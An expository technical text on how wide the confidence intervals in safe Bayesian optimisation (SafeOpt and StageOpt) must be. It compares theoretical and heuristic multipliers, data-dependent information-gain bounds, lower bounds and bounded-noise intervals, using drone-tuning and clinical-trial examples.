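Many applications measure several functions in each experiment, such as a performance score and one or more safety scores. Berkenkamp and colleagues combine them into a single function h(x, i), where i identifies the score, and apply the confidence bound to h. The model can then use correlations between the scores, but each score counts as a separate reading in γ. The maximum in γ is taken as if the experimenter could choose a setting for each reading separately, although every experiment measures all the functions at the same setting.

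The norm bound also grows. If two functions have independent kernels and each has norm at most 10, their squared norms add, so the combined function can have a norm as large as 14.1. With two such functions, the multiplier in the running example is 18.4 after one experiment.

Functions that are modelled separately can use a smaller multiplier. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) gives the objective and the safety function their own norm bounds and information gains, and divides the failure probability between them. In the same example, this changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ) and gives a multiplier of 13.9. After 100 experiments with candidates spanning two length-scales, the explicit bounds on the information gain give multipliers of 23.8 for the combined function and 17.3 for separate ones. If the model includes no correlation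 between the scores, combining them therefore widens the intervals and brings no benefit.

Finally, the experimenter may choose a norm bound B well above the true norm as a precaution. In the running example, raising B from 10 to 20 increases the number of readings needed to certify the seed from three to seven. Once the norm term dominates, that number grows roughly with the square of B.

Inconsistent notation can inflate the norm term by accident. The StageOpt paper describes B as a bound on the norm, but its theorems assume that the squared norm is at most B and still use B, rather than its square root, in the multiplier. Someone who follows the theorems literally for a function of norm 10 would set B = 100 and get a multiplier above 100. For a norm below 1, the same mistake is dangerous because the square is smaller than the norm, so the interval may be too narrow.

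### How width slows expansion

A wide interval delays the first new setting, and it also raises the number of trials after which theory can promise that the search is complete. For one safety function, Sui and colleagues prove that StageOpt has finished expanding the safe set, up to an accuracy ε, after t trials, provided that

t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²

N is the number of settings the algorithm could ever reach safely from the seed, and C is 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²), where σ is the noise level. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the same condition for their algorithm, and each function is again counted separately in γ.

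The condition follows from how the algorithm chooses its trials. It always measures where the interval is widest, and the width there is 2βσ_{t−1}. The information gain limits the sum of the squared standard deviations over the run, so within t trials the widest interval must have been no larger than √(Cβ_t²γ_t/t) at least once. Once this bound is below ε, either the safe set grows or there is nothing left to add. The safe set can grow at most N times, which gives the factor N + 1. The theorem applies to the version of the algorithm with a Lipschitz constant.

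The condition on the number of trials contains the square of the multiplier, which itself depends on the information gain γ_t, so γ_t counts twice. With 21 candidates spaced 0.1 length-scales apart and an accuracy of 0.5, the running example meets this condition only after about 5.9 million trials if the multiplier is the self-normalised one and γ_t is replaced by its explicit bound. A constant multiplier of 2 lowers the figure to about 28,000, but the theorem does not apply to a constant that does not guarantee valid intervals. Both figures are upper limits from a worst-case proof, and real searches finish far sooner.

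For the drone's Matérn kernel with two parameters, γ_t grows like t^(2/5) and β_t² eventually grows at the same rate, so the left side of the condition grows only like t^(1/5). Halving ε makes the right side four times as large, which requires about 1,000 times as many trials, compared with about ten times as many for a fixed multiplier. With three parameters, β_t²γ_t grows as fast as t, so the condition may never hold for a small enough ε.

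### What slow exploration costs

An algorithm that never leaves the seed is safe but useless. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that each experiment takes time and wears out the robot. The drone flew badly with its starting gains, so staying close to them would have defeated the purpose of tuning.

In the clinical experiments with StageOpt, a patient must undergo any extra trials that wider intervals require. Sui and colleagues report 564 trials over ten weeks of stimulation meant to improve the grip of one tetraplegic patient. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and its choices clearly beat the physicians' best one after about 400. If wider intervals had doubled the number of trials needed for expansion, the ten weeks would have ended before the algorithm covered the safe region.

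Slow expansion can also go unnoticed. In their simulations, Sui and colleagues end StageOpt's expansion stage when the safe region has not grown for ten trials. That works if the region has reached the true boundary, but it may also stop growing because the intervals are too wide, and the algorithm will then optimise within a small area around the seed. In the running example with candidates 0.1 length-scales apart, the theoretical multiplier would trigger the rule after the first ten trials.

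The same simulations also test constrained expected improvement, a rival method that limits the failure probability only for each trial separately. To match a 10 per cent failure probability over a run of 100 trials, Sui and colleagues allow it 0.1 per cent per trial. Under a normal distribution, this raises the one-sided multiplier to 3.09, from 1.28 at 10 per cent per trial. The method then explored too cautiously to find the optimum. The comparison does not isolate the effect of width, because the rival also chooses its trials differently, but a multiplier of about 3 is still far below 13.7.

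Control engineers have a further reason to want narrow intervals. Fiedler and colleagues consider controllers that must work for every system compatible with the interval. A wider interval includes more systems, and a controller that has to handle them all performs worse on the real one. If the interval is too wide, such a controller may not exist.

### What the developers say and do

Berkenkamp and colleagues, who prove these bounds, write that the theoretical multiplier "may be impractically conservative for experiments", and they illustrate their algorithm with intervals of two standard deviations. The StageOpt paper also uses two standard deviations in its illustrations, although its theorems use the full formula.

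In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe called the existing rigorous bounds "too conservative to be useful in applications". In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues added that the bounds can "completely prevent exploration", and that every implementation of SafeOpt that they knew of used a heuristic instead. They do not think this excuses the heuristics, which lose the safety guarantee.

Losalka and Scarlett prove their theorems for valid confidence bounds but use a constant multiplier of 3 in all their experiments, because theoretical values "tend to be overly cautious". Most of these experiments have no noise (R = 0), so the noise part of the theoretical multiplier vanishes, however large γ_t is, and only B remains. The choice of 3 in those experiments therefore has nothing to do with loose constants or the maximum information gain. For a fixed kernel, 3 is valid if the norm of the function is at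 most 3.

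## Using the information actually gained instead of the maximum

Besides using a constant multiplier, one can narrow the intervals by replacing the maximum information gain with the information actually gained. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend this substitution and state in a single sentence, without proof, that it keeps the safety guarantee. It does, and the derivation of the general bound already contains a proof.

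After t readings, the multiplier becomes

B + (R/√λ) √( 2I_t + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where I_t = ½ ln det(I + K_t/λ) is the empirical information gain, calculated for the settings the algorithm has actually tried. The substitution should go into this general bound. Making it in Lemma 4.1 of Berkenkamp and colleagues would leave the factor 4σ in place, which is too small when the noise level is low.

### Why safety does not need the maximum

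The bound on the bias term and the self-normalised inequality for the noise both hold without γ_t. Besides the norm bound and the sub-Gaussian condition, the derivation assumes only that each setting depends on earlier readings and not on the noise in its own reading.

That premise still holds when the multiplier depends on the settings tried. The algorithm uses the multiplier to choose setting t, but computes it from the first t − 1 settings, which can no longer change. The inequality covers any rule of this kind. It does not cover an experimenter who deletes a reading because it looks odd, since the settings left in K_t would then depend on the noise in their own readings.

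The safety proof does not depend on γ_t, because if all the intervals hold, every certified setting is safe however the multiplier was chosen. Since γ_t is a maximum, I_t cannot exceed it, so using I_t instead never increases the multiplier. For the same readings, the posterior mean and standard deviation are unchanged, so the new interval lies inside the old one. The algorithm therefore certifies every setting it would have certified before, and possibly more. Over a whole run, the two versions' readings will differ, because a larger safe set leads to different trials.

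The theorem on the number of trials also still holds for the version of the algorithm with a Lipschitz constant, because its proof needs only an upper limit on the multiplier, which γ_t still provides. However, the experimenter can no longer predict the multiplier. Before the first trial, γ_30 gives a ceiling on its value after thirty trials, but the actual value depends on where those trials fall. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues likewise noted that, in control, a bound that depends on the data gives no guarantee in advance, but an engineer who designs the controller after collecting the data does not need one. SafeOpt needs an interval only for the data it already has, so it can use such a bound at every step.

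### Adding up the information during a run

The algorithm can keep I_t as a running total:

I_t = I_{t−1} + ½ ln( 1 + σ²_{t−1}(x_t)/λ )

The algorithm has already computed the standard deviation σ_{t−1}(x_t) to decide whether x_t was safe, so it can add the new term before the drone takes off. The result of the flight changes the posterior mean but not the next multiplier.

Much Gaussian process software computes a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix that gives K_t + λI when multiplied by its own transpose. The square of its s-th diagonal entry is λ + σ²_{s−1}(x_s), and multiplying these squares gives the determinant with little extra computation. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues noted that determinants can take a lot of computation but that typical applications of SafeOpt involve few trials. For large data sets, the 2021 paper suggests approximating the logarithm of the determinant with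 a method that has a known error limit, and adding that limit as a margin.

If the posterior mean and standard deviation use t readings, the information total in the multiplier must include all t terms. In the running example, leaving out the latest term after the first reading would give a multiplier of 13.0 instead of 13.7. The total must also use the same kernel and regulariser as the posterior, and both must stay fixed throughout the run.

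With several measured functions, each score adds its own term to the sum. Suppose one experiment gives two scores, each with prior variance 1, and the model assigns them a correlation of 0.9 at the same setting. The first score adds 2.31 and reduces the variance of the second to 0.198, so the second adds only 1.52, compared with 2.31 if the scores were independent. The maximum in γ also allows a different setting for each score, which the sum avoids by using the actual settings.

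### Thirty trials in the running example

To see the size of the saving, take thirty trials with illustrative variances. The first trial has a variance of 1 beforehand, because there is no data yet. The next nine each have a variance of 0.05, which is what remains about 0.2 length-scales away from a single reading. The last twenty have a variance of 0.005, roughly what remains at a setting after two readings there. The information gains are

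1 × ½ ln 101 = 2.31

9 × ½ ln 6 = 8.06

20 × ½ ln 1.5 = 4.05

and they add up to I_30 = 14.4. A crude ceiling comes from treating all thirty settings as uncorrelated, so that each trial adds 2.31 and the total is 69.2.

| Trials so far | I_t | Multiplier from I_t | Multiplier from the crude ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 20.1 |
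| 30 | 14.4 | 16.2 | 22.2 |

At a setting with a posterior variance of 0.005, the mean has to lie 1.14 above the threshold with the smaller multiplier and 1.57 above it with the larger one. This is a real improvement, but the smaller multiplier, 16.2, is still far above the constants practitioners use. The norm bound contributes 10 of the 16.2. The allowed failure probability would add 3.0 even with no information gain, so the information from thirty trials accounts for only 3.1.

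Using the information actually gained instead of the maximum roughly halves the noise part of the multiplier, from 12.2 to 6.2, and leaves the norm part, B, unchanged. The multiplier falls by 27 per cent when B is 10. It would fall by 45 per cent if B were 1 and by only 5 per cent if B were 100.

The comparison also depends on how tight the ceiling on γ_30 is. If the candidates spanned only two length-scales, thirty uncorrelated settings would not fit among them. The explicit bound derived earlier then limits γ_30 to 16.9, which gives a multiplier of 16.6 before the first trial. Using an actual information gain of 14.4 instead would lower the multiplier by only 0.4.

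The result is similar at the seed. After ten readings there that average 1, the information gain is 3.5 and the multiplier is 14.0, compared with 16.0 from the explicit bound on γ_10. The algorithm can then certify settings up to 0.064 length-scales away instead of 0.054. After a hundred readings, it can certify settings up to 0.069 length-scales away instead of 0.057. If the candidates are 0.1 length-scales apart, it still cannot certify any candidate other than the seed.

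### Clustered and spread-out trials

The saving is largest when all the trials use the same setting. In the running example, n readings at a single setting give an information gain of ½ ln(1 + n/λ), so taking ten times as many readings adds only about 1.15 to the gain. This is the smallest gain possible from n readings, because the determinant of I + K_n/λ is at least 1 plus the trace of K_n/λ, and that trace is n/λ wherever the settings lie. After thirty trials, the multiplier is therefore between 14.1, if every trial is at one setting, and 22.2, if no trials are correlated.

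A safe algorithm tends to stay towards the lower end while it is expanding. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that the most uncertain certified settings typically lie on the boundary of the safe set, and these are the settings their algorithm tries first. They cannot be very uncertain, however. When the algorithm relies on intervals alone, it certifies a setting only if

σ_{t−1}(x) ≤ (μ_{t−1}(x) − h)/β_t

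If the multiplier is 13.7, a certified point whose mean is 1 above the threshold has a variance of at most 0.0053, and a trial there adds at most 0.21 to the information gain. After two trials at the seed and then 28 certified trials whose means are at most 1 above the threshold, the multiplier would be at most about 15.1. A large multiplier thus forces the algorithm to take small steps, which slow the multiplier's growth.

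The nine trials at variance 0.05 in the table are bolder, and the algorithm may run them only where the mean is at least 3.1 to 3.4 above the threshold, depending on the multiplier at that step. They are realistic for a function that is well above the threshold near the seed, which is also when safe exploration is easiest.

The saving shrinks as the trials spread out, and it vanishes if the trials are the most informative ones possible. By the result on the greedy rule, an algorithm that always measured the most uncertain candidate in the whole domain would gain at least 63 per cent of γ_t. Replacing the exact γ_t with I_t could then reduce the noise part of the multiplier by at most about a fifth. In practice the saving would be larger, because the experimenter usually has only an upper bound on γ_t.

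The drone flights included both patterns. The first three trials of the linear controller lay close together near the starting gains. Later trials covered the safe region more coarsely, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. However, the model for these flights assumed so much noise that the pattern would have had little effect on the multiplier. With a prior variance one quarter of the noise variance, thirty flights at one pair of gains would give an information gain of 1.1, and thirty uncorrelated flights would give 3.3. For δ = 0.01 and R² = λ, the noise part of the multiplier would be 3.4 in the first case and 4.0 in the second.

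### The formula in print

The mathematics behind this multiplier is older than SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) point out that the bound follows from a theorem and a later remark in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*. They add that the explicit formula seems not to have appeared before and that machine learning researchers have seldom used the result, although a few recent papers, including *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, have rediscovered it.

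Fiedler and colleagues had reached a similar bound another way in 2021, by leaving out the last step of Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof, where γ_t replaces the determinant. They noted that bandit researchers seemed to know such data-dependent bounds well, but hardly anyone applied them, and control engineers appeared not to have tried them.

The theorem as printed in 2021 should not go straight into code. Its multiplier is

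B + R √( ln det(K_t + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and λ. The factor 1/√λ appears in the proof but is missing from the result. For λ below 1, there is a second problem. The proof replaces λ with 1 inside an inverse matrix and claims that this cannot make the noise term smaller, when in fact it does. In the running example, the printed formula gives 10.3 after one reading instead of 13.7.

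When the norm bound is small, the error breaks the guarantee. In the earlier counterexample with a single setting and B = 0.1, the printed multiplier after one reading is 0.41, and the interval misses f about 68 per cent of the time. The 2024 paper restates the bound with R/√λ in front of the square root and K_t/λ inside the determinant. This agrees with the general bound for λ below 1, but for λ above 1 it adds t ln λ under the square root and so is slightly wider than necessary.

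The 2024 paper then gives the form derived from the thesis, and the preprint has a slip of its own. Its equation (7) has

2 ln( (1/δ) det(I + K_t/λ) )

under the square root, but the next line of the paper uses ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ). The two agree only if the determinant in the first expression has an exponent of ½. Anyone implementing the formula, whether from the preprint or from the journal version, should check for that exponent. Leaving it out costs efficiency and not safety, because it counts the information gain twice. For the thirty trials above, the multiplier would be 18.2 instead of 16.2.

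Fiedler and colleagues call this algorithm Real-β-SafeOpt. It is the original SafeOpt, including the Lipschitz constant and the intersection with earlier intervals, but it computes the multiplier from the determinant after each reading instead of using a heuristic. The user has to supply B, R and the Lipschitz constant. They chose the name to emphasise that β_t is theoretically sound, and they wanted the algorithm people run to be the one the theorem covers.

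The 2021 paper also gives an interval with no determinant, for settings chosen independently of the noise. Its allowance for noise is a bound on the size of the noise vector, multiplied by the length of the vector of weights that the posterior mean gives to the readings. SafeOpt cannot use this interval, because SafeOpt's settings depend on earlier noise. Even where the interval applies, it is not always narrower than the general bound. For ten planned readings at the seed of the running example, it allows 0.18 for noise, while the general bound allows 0.13 and also covers every other number of readings.

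### The 2021 simulations

To measure how often their intervals fail, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions of norm 2 on the range from −1 to 1. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 50 uniformly random settings and normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. They used the true norm as B, with R = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. A data set counted as a failure if the function left the interval at any of 1,000 grid points. They ran the test with a squared exponential kernel and with a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, both with a length-scale of 0.2.

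The published multipliers come from the formula as printed. For the squared exponential kernel, solving that formula for the log determinant gives values between 14.7 and 14.8 at all four values of δ. Restoring the factor 1/√λ multiplies the noise part by √2, and dividing K_t by λ inside the determinant increases the noise part further. The last two columns below include only the first correction, so their values are lower limits on the valid multipliers.

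| δ | Published, squared exponential | Published, Matérn | Corrected, squared exponential | Corrected, Matérn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.20 | 4.33 | at least 5.1 | at least 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.45 | 4.57 | at least 5.4 | at least 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 4.78 | at least 5.7 | at least 5.9 |
| 0.0001 | 4.88 | 4.98 | at least 6.0 | at least 6.2 |

No interval failed in any of the 500,000 data sets for either kernel. The corrected intervals are wider, so they would also have covered the same functions. Fiedler and colleagues describe the published values as roughly in the range of the heuristics practitioners use. The corrected values are somewhat higher, but still much closer to those heuristics than the 16.2 of the running example, mainly because the norm bound here is 2 instead of 10.

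They also tested whether smaller multipliers would have been enough by trying 20 evenly spaced values between 2 and the published value for δ = 0.01. With the Matérn kernel, even a multiplier of 2 produced no failures. With the squared exponential kernel, multipliers close to 2 failed much more often than 1 per cent of the time for the worst of the 50 functions.

The result depended on how they generated the functions. One method added up kernel bumps at random places, and the other combined functions from an orthonormal basis of the kernel's space. Functions built from the basis left the narrow intervals more often and seemed to make sharper turns, although their norm was the same. Fiedler and colleagues warn that a bound can look too cautious simply because the test functions are easy. The simulations also used random settings and checked the intervals only after the fiftieth reading, whereas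 the theorem covers every number of readings, even when the settings are chosen in response to noise.

The same paper applies the bound to a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force. A controller plans ahead to keep the system within its limits for every force inside the interval. Before learning, the controller had to allow for any force between −7 and 7. After 100 readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the intervals left it much more room to operate.

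Part of that gain comes from the norm assumption alone. The kernel has a prior variance of 4 and the function has norm 2, so the force cannot exceed 4 in either direction even without data. The missing factor 1/√λ also matters more here than in the first simulations. If the regulariser equals the noise variance of 0.0001, the printed formula makes the noise part at least 100 times too small. The claim that the controller keeps its guarantees with 99.9 per cent probability would then need a new calculation with the corrected multiplier.

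## Whether a valid interval can be narrower

The multiplier based on the information actually gained still contains a square root that grows as readings accumulate. Whether a valid interval needs that root depends on how the experimenter chooses the settings.

### Settings chosen before the first reading

Suppose the experimenter chooses all t settings before taking any reading. The posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights z = (K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x), so the noise contributes zᵀε to the error. The weights depend only on the settings, so they are fixed in advance. Therefore zᵀε is sub-Gaussian with constant R‖z‖, where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

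The posterior variance limits how large the weights can be. In the feature notation of the earlier derivation,

σ_t²(x) = ‖φ(x) − Σ z_s φ(x_s)‖² + λ‖z‖²

so ‖z‖ is at most σ_t(x)/√λ. The bias is at most Bσ_t(x), as before. At any one setting, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ_t(x) − f(x)| ≤ [ B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(2/δ)) ] σ_t(x)

*Open Problem* (Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi, 2021) compares this interval, which is for fixed designs, with the sequential one. The formula for the fixed-design interval has no information gain term. In the running example its multiplier is 13.3, whether there are ten readings or ten thousand.

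Covering more settings and more steps adds only logarithmic terms to the multiplier. The multiplier that covers 1,000 candidates at every step of the run is 17.3 after 1,000 readings. When the settings depend on earlier results, the general bound gives 18.3 if the candidates span two length-scales and 78.0 if the domain is large enough to keep all the readings far apart. This dependence therefore increases the multiplier much more on a large domain than on a small one.

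The formula for fixed designs can be tightened further because the bias and the noise cannot both be at their largest. The first term of the variance identity limits the bias, the second limits the noise, and the two terms have a fixed total. The sum in the multiplier can therefore be replaced by √(B² + (R²/λ)·2 ln(2/δ)), which is 10.5 instead of 13.3.

An experimenter who commits in advance to ten trials at the seed can use this result. With 21 candidates, the multiplier is 10.8, compared with 14.0 when it is calculated from the information gained. If the ten readings average 1, the algorithm can certify settings within 0.087 length-scales of the seed instead of 0.064. The guarantee holds only immediately after the tenth reading, and any later step needs its own share of δ.

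### How results get into the error

Once a result influences the next choice, the weights z depend on the noise. Suppose a function equals 2 at the seed, and an experimenter repeats the seed if the first reading is below 2 and otherwise moves to a distant setting. If the first reading is too high, by 0.08 on average, the error remains because the seed is not measured again. If it is too low, averaging it with a second reading halves the error to about 0.04. The estimate at the seed is therefore 0.02 too high on average, ignoring the slight shrinkage from the regulariser, even though each reading is unbiased.

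A bias of 0.02 is harmless when the interval extends more than 1 on either side of the mean. But a long run contains many such decisions, and a rule that coordinates them can make their effects add up at one setting. The self-normalised inequality includes the √γ_t term to allow for every such rule.

### The open problem

Vakili and colleagues asked how slowly a valid sequential multiplier can grow with the number of readings n, and in particular whether it needs the factor √γ_n. They expected that a term of order d log n, up to further logarithms, could replace this factor. That would make the multiplier much smaller for a kernel whose information gain grows like a power of n.

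Their main reason for suspecting that the interval could be narrower came from regret bounds. The standard analysis of GP-UCB, which always tries the setting with the highest upper bound and has no safety constraint, gives regret of order γ_N√N after N trials. Several other algorithms achieve √(Nγ_N). One of them, by Li and Scarlett, works in batches and resets the Gaussian process at the start of each batch, so that the interval for fixed designs applies within it. The weaker result for GP-UCB therefore seemed likely to reflect a loose interval rather than a fault in the algorithm.

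Lattimore's *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (2023) gave the opposite answer for a continuous-time version of the problem, where the sequential bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cannot be improved in general. His experiments suggested the same for separate readings, but he did not have a proof. His lower bound also concerned a direction in feature space that matches no actual setting, on a domain that grows with n.

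### A design that steers by past noise

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved the discrete-time result for one family of kernels. Their λ is the square root of the regulariser used here, and their γ_n omits the factor of one half. The formulas below use the notation of the earlier sections.

Each setting has two coordinates, a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 2π. The kernel adds a linear part and a periodic Sobolev part:

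k((a, b), (a′, b′)) = aa′ + Σ α_l cos(l(b − b′))

where α_l is proportional to l^(−2s) and the weights add up to 1. Functions in this space are a slope times a, plus a periodic curve in b, and the number s > 1/2 sets how smooth the curve must be. The maximum information gain grows like (n/λ)^(1/(2s)). The true function is −Ba, so its periodic curve is zero, but the model does not know that.

The design fixes every value of b in advance. It visits n/20 equally spaced points (rounded down) in the same order twenty times, and takes any remaining readings at b = 0. Only a responds to the results. Whoever runs the design knows the true function, so the residual y_j + Ba_j equals the noise ε_j exactly. The next value of a is

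a_i = −(κ/R) Σ_{j<i} L_ij ε_j

clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The numbers L_ij come from factorising λI + K°, where K° is the kernel matrix of the periodic part alone, and κ is a small scale factor.

To estimate the slope, the model looks at how the readings vary with a after allowing for a possible periodic curve. The noise enters this estimate through aᵀ(λI + K°)⁻¹ε. If the values of a were fixed in advance, this quantity would average zero. Under the steering rule, before clipping, its average is R√E_n, with

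E_n = Σ_i [ 1/(λ + v_{−i}) − 1/(λ + v_{<i}) ]

Here v_{<i} is the model's variance for the periodic part at b_i given the earlier readings, and v_{−i} is the variance given all the other readings, including later ones. E_n is large when later readings are very informative about earlier ones, which is why the design makes twenty passes. Hu and Simchi-Levi show that λE_n grows at the same rate as γ_n.

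The scale factor κ is 1/√E_n. It keeps the values of a so small that the posterior variance of the slope typically falls only from 1 to about one half. The model therefore stays about as uncertain as it was, while the noise in its estimate grows like √γ_n. Once n is large enough, with probability at least 6/11, the error at the point (1, 0), measured in posterior standard deviations, is at least of order

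B + (R/√λ) √γ_n

The failure occurs at the point (1, 0), which is fixed before any reading, so it does not come from searching the domain for the worst setting. Any predetermined multiplier with a failure probability of at most one half must be at least this large. The general upper bound has the same order, which determines the growth rate for this kernel.

Hu and Simchi-Levi show that on this instance any data-dependent multiplier with coverage 1 − δ must also reach this order with probability at least 6/11 − δ, which is about 54 per cent for δ = 0.01. The multiplier based on I_t does reach it, because this design gains information of order γ_n. The savings from clustered trials in the previous section remain valid, but no better use of the same data can remove the square root for every design.

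### What the lower bound leaves open

The result fixes the growth rate but gives little indication of how large a usable multiplier must be. In the proof, the guaranteed error is about 0.11B plus 0.01 times (R/√λ)√(λE_n), and λE_n must exceed about 19,000. At that threshold, with B = 10 and λ = R², the proof rules out multipliers below 2.5, whereas the general bound gives at least 149. For s = 1 and λ = 0.01, the explicit constants apply only after roughly ten billion readings.

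Much of that gap comes from the proof. If each random term takes its typical value and E_n is large, the error is about 0.7(B + R√E_n) standard deviations. However, the theorem is unsuitable for calculating a multiplier for a run of thirty flights.

The kernel is also special, since the design works by corrupting the estimate of a linear slope. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone causes the same inflation. A narrower interval would help less with the squared exponential kernel, because γ_n grows only like a power of ln n. For the drone's Matérn kernel with two parameters, √γ_n grows like n^(1/5), so ten times as many readings multiply that term by about 1.6. The kind of interval Vakili and colleagues hoped for would avoid most of this growth.

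SafeOpt chooses settings by the width of their intervals, so past noise affects its choice only by changing which settings count as safe, as possible maximisers or as possible expanders. This choice is not adversarial either. The steering rule requires the exact noise in each reading, which nobody could know without already knowing f.

This makes it plausible that SafeOpt could safely use a smaller multiplier, but does not prove it. Hu and Simchi-Levi say that their result does not rule out an analysis specific to GP-UCB's design, and the same holds for SafeOpt. Until someone carries out such an analysis, an experimenter who wants the whole-run guarantee and chooses settings from past results has to keep the square root in the multiplier.

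### More from the same inequality

There are ways to narrow the interval besides a slower growth rate. Hu and Simchi-Levi cite Flynn and Reeb's *Tighter confidence bounds for sequential kernel regression* (2024) for tighter bounds in the same sequential setting. The last step in deriving the general bound also adds unnecessary width. It turns a statement about the noise into a multiplier, and in doing so adds the largest possible bias to the largest possible noise at every setting.

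The experimenter can skip that step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function meets two conditions at every step of the run:

‖f‖ ≤ B

(y − f_t)ᵀ K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ (y − f_t) ≤ R² ( 2I_t + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where f_t is the column of its values at the measured settings. The lower bound at x is then the smallest value of f(x) among all functions that meet both. The whole-run guarantee is unchanged, because it rests on the same event, and the new interval always lies inside the old one.

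In the running example with one reading of 1 at the seed, the second condition limits the noise in that reading to 0.37. The lower bound at the seed is therefore 0.63, where the multiplier of 13.7 gave −0.37. The seed passes at once. The gain continues as readings at the seed accumulate, if they still average 1:

| Readings at the seed | Reach with the multiplier from I_t | Reach with the two conditions |
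|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.063 length-scales |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.096 |

Exact readings at the seed would give a reach of 0.10, so after a hundred trials a better treatment of the noise would gain almost nothing. Candidates 0.1 length-scales apart are still just out of reach, now because of the norm bound. Computing the narrower interval requires solving a small convex optimisation problem for each candidate at each step, instead of evaluating a formula.

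An easier remedy is to use a smaller regulariser, which the general bound permits if the experimenter fixes it before the run. With λ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the multiplier after one reading rises from 13.7 to 52.9, but the standard deviation at the seed falls from 0.0995 to 0.01. The interval there is less than half as wide, and the seed passes with a lower bound of 0.47. Farther from the seed, the larger multiplier widens the interval, and the reach is only 0.016 length-scales. A small regulariser therefore helps to certify a measured setting but hinders expansion beyond it.

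### Optimal intervals when the noise has a hard limit

If no reading can be off by more than a known amount, bounding f(x) does not require probability. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, assume such a limit w̄ and a bound B on the norm of f. At each setting x, their interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of f(x) among all functions with norm at most B that pass within w̄ of every reading. No narrower interval is valid under these assumptions, because f(x) could equal either end.

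The search runs over infinitely many functions, but Scharnhorst and colleagues prove that it reduces exactly to a convex program with one variable for each measured setting and one for f(x). The result does not assume independence and holds whether the experimenter chose the settings in advance, based them on past results or tried to exploit the noise, so the intervals do not need the extra width from √γ_t. A new reading can only narrow the intervals, provided the two assumed limits are correct.

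For a comparison they used a function of two variables, a squared exponential kernel, a norm bound of 1,200 and 100 readings. The figures are average distances between the upper and lower bounds when the noise limit was 5:

| Method | Readings on a grid | Readings at random places |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal interval | 20.3 | 40.0 |
| Closed-form version | 49.2 | 312.4 |
| Gaussian process interval | 1,090.2 | 1,117.0 |

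The Gaussian process interval used the formula with the factor 4σ, which an earlier section examined, and the information actually gained from the 100 readings. Information gain adds very little to the interval's width here, because the norm bound accounts for 1,200 of a multiplier of at most about 1,232. Scharnhorst and colleagues also attribute the width mainly to the product of the norm bound and the standard deviation. When they doubled the norm bound, the Gaussian process interval on the grid widened to 2,158, while the optimal one widened only to 24.4.

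The comparison also puts the Gaussian process at an unnecessary disadvantage. Its kernel had a prior variance of 1, although the function takes values near −80, so the model gave the readings far too little weight. Multiplying the kernel by 1,200² describes the same set of functions with a norm bound of 1. The general bound for sub-Gaussian noise would then give a width of at most about 143 at every measured setting. That is still much wider than the optimal interval, but most of the fifty-fold gap comes from the scaling.

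A hard noise limit is a strong assumption. Normal noise is unbounded, so the experimenter has to choose a limit that the noise will probably stay within for every reading. In the running example, the noise in a single reading stays within ±0.26 with probability 99 per cent, but the probability that it does so in all of 100 readings is only 37 per cent. To raise that probability to 99 per cent, the limit has to be ±0.39. After one reading of 1, the lower bound at the seed is then 0.61, about the same as the 0.63 from the two conditions above.

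Repeated readings help less than they do under the sub-Gaussian assumption. The method allows for a constant error in every reading, so it cannot average the noise away. If a hundred readings at the seed were all exactly 1, the lower bound would still be 0.61. It rises only when the readings differ, because the highest reading minus 0.39 is a valid lower bound. If no function fits all the readings, the program has no solution, and the experimenter learns that one of the assumed limits is wrong.

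Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, extend the method to functions with several outputs and to noise inside an intersection of ellipsoids. This covers a limit on each reading, a limit on the total squared noise, and errors that are larger in one direction than in another. Their solution again has the form of a posterior mean plus a multiplier times a posterior standard deviation. For a single output with limit w̄ on each of t readings and the same regulariser λ for all of them, the multiplier is

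β = √( B² + t w̄²/λ − yᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹y )

This multiplier contains the readings themselves, unlike the earlier ones. The last term subtracts the part of the norm and noise allowance that the readings have already used up.

Every positive λ gives a valid interval, and the experimenter may choose λ separately for each candidate after seeing the data. Using a separate λ for each reading, in the best combination, gives the optimal interval. In an example with one reading of 1 at the seed and w̄ = 0.258, the multiplier is 10.3 and the lower bound is −0.03 when λ = 0.01. When λ = 0.0001, the multiplier is 27.7 and the lower bound is 0.72, close to the best possible value of 0.74.

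Ordinary gradient descent can find the optimal λ because the problem is smooth and any point with zero gradient is a global optimum. Stopping early gives a wider interval that is still valid. If K_t is invertible, the same formula with a single ellipsoid also solves the two-condition problem for sub-Gaussian noise, with only one number to optimise.

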